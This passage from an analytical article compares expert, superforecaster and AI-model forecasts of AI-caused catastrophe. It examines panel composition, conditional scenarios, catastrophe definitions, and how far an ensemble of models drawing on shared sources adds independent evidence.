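| AIRO, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The experts' median for 2100 was 12% in 2022 and 5% in 2026, but these forecasts came from different experts, so the drop doesn't show that experts became less worried. The tournament's small group leaned towards people who already took existential risk seriously. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts answered that earlier round of the panel: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks.

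Suppose safety researchers gave 12% and economists 2% in both years. The median would be 12% for a panel of mostly safety researchers and 2% for a panel of mostly economists, even though nobody had changed their mind. The procedures also differed, as the tournament's experts debated for months before giving their final answers. They interpreted "AI-caused disaster" broadly, while LEAP asked about a catastrophe caused directly by AI, which may have led people to exclude some wars and epidemics.

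To measure a real trend, researchers have to ask the same people twice. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* does this for a question about AI's importance. Among experts who answered both the first and eighth rounds, the share who thought it most likely that AI would be the "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%. No such comparison exists between the tournament's catastrophe forecasts and LEAP's.

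*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends building forecasts around conditional questions, and LEAP did so for catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median forecasts for a slow scenario, in which AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

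| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The experts' catastrophe forecasts vary with the speed of AI progress by a factor of 5 for 2050 and 2100, and by a factor of more than 12 for 2030. Anyone who thinks recent progress puts the world closer to the rapid scenario has reason to use a figure nearer to 10% than 5%.

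It is harder to say how likely the panel thought the rapid scenario was, because participants in an earlier round predicted what share of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, not the probability of each scenario. The Institute corrected its first account of the results after critics pointed this out.

The Institute also calculated the share of total catastrophe risk that each respondent attributed to AI, by dividing the person's forecast of an AI catastrophe by their forecast of a catastrophe from any cause. Among experts, the median share for this century was 67% in the rapid scenario and roughly 30% in the slow one. For the rapid scenario, dividing the median forecasts gives the same answer, since they were 10% for AI and 15% for all causes. The tournament's published results don't include a median of individual ratios for catastrophe or extinction.

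For catastrophe, the Institute's summary discusses only the experts' medians, so it has no updated figure to compare with the superforecasters' 2.13%. For a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by 2050, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance and the median expert 62%. The superforecasters in 2022 may therefore have doubted that AI would do harm on an enormous scale, rather than that it would do serious harm at all. However, the two surveys were several years apart, and many of the participants were different.

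Some other recent figures look much higher because their definition of "catastrophic" includes smaller disasters. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues judged each of 24 AI risks more than 5% likely to have catastrophic outcomes, but the survey's threshold was a million deaths, about one eight-hundredth of the tournament's.

### Forecasts by AI models

AIRO takes the median forecast of four leading AI models. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the models at its launch were GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. Their median forecast for an AI catastrophe by 2050 was 6%. The lowest was 1.5%, from Opus 5, and the highest was 7.5%, from GPT-6 Astra. The median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, so the other two forecasts were between 4.5% and 7.5%. This means that three of the forecasts were fairly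 close together and Opus 5's was much lower.

The case for taking these forecasts seriously is that AI models now forecast about as well as the best humans on questions that resolve soon. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that AI systems matched superforecasters in May 2026 on questions drawn from datasets. By July, one system also ranked above them on prediction-market questions, which often require judgement about one-off events.

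A Metaculus competition had a similar result. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to be statistically significant. A year earlier, the professionals had led by 20 points. But four of the professionals finished above every individual AI system.

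Like the superforecasters' record, this one is limited to questions with early answers. Neither humans nor AI models have shown that they can forecast an unprecedented event decades ahead.

The models' answers may also come largely from human forecasts. Kauk (2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*) asked 241 language models for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment. The median was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. For 1,321 AI researchers who answered the same question, that range was 0% to 70%. About 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Kauk concludes that the models' answers are probably not independent judgements and may convey a consensus that does not exist among humans.

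AIRO's models have even more opportunity to reuse earlier forecasts, because each one searches the web and reads sources before answering, and the tournament's results are online. AIRO's 12.3% for 2100 is almost the same as the tournament experts' 12%, but a model's forecast adds no evidence if the model found the experts' figure and stayed close to it. LEAP's experts had given 5% a few months earlier, so the models were not simply copying the latest survey.

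Shared sources also limit what an ensemble can achieve. If *n* forecasts are equally uncertain and each pair of errors has a correlation of *r*, their average is as reliable as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent forecasts. With four models and a correlation of 0.8, that comes to about 1.2. Nobody knows the real correlation for forecasts about 2100, but models trained on much the same text are unlikely to be wrong in unrelated ways. AIRO therefore deserves to count as roughly one more well-read forecaster, not as four.

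Kauk also found that more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, produced higher risk estimates. The typical model's estimate rose from 7% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. An ensemble of the most capable models may therefore give higher forecasts than a broader selection. It is unclear whether more capable models give higher estimates because they assess the danger more accurately or because their developers train them differently.

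AIRO covers disempowerment, which the tournament left out, as well as epidemics, cyberattacks and AI incidents of various sizes. But neither the Institute's description of AIRO nor its summary of LEAP's 2026 round mentions a question about extinction, so their catastrophe forecasts can't be used to update the tournament's ratio between catastrophe and extinction forecasts. AIRO runs every week, and adding a question about whether AI will leave fewer than 5,000 people alive would give a ratio for each model. Adding the same question to LEAP would give one for each expert and superforecaster.
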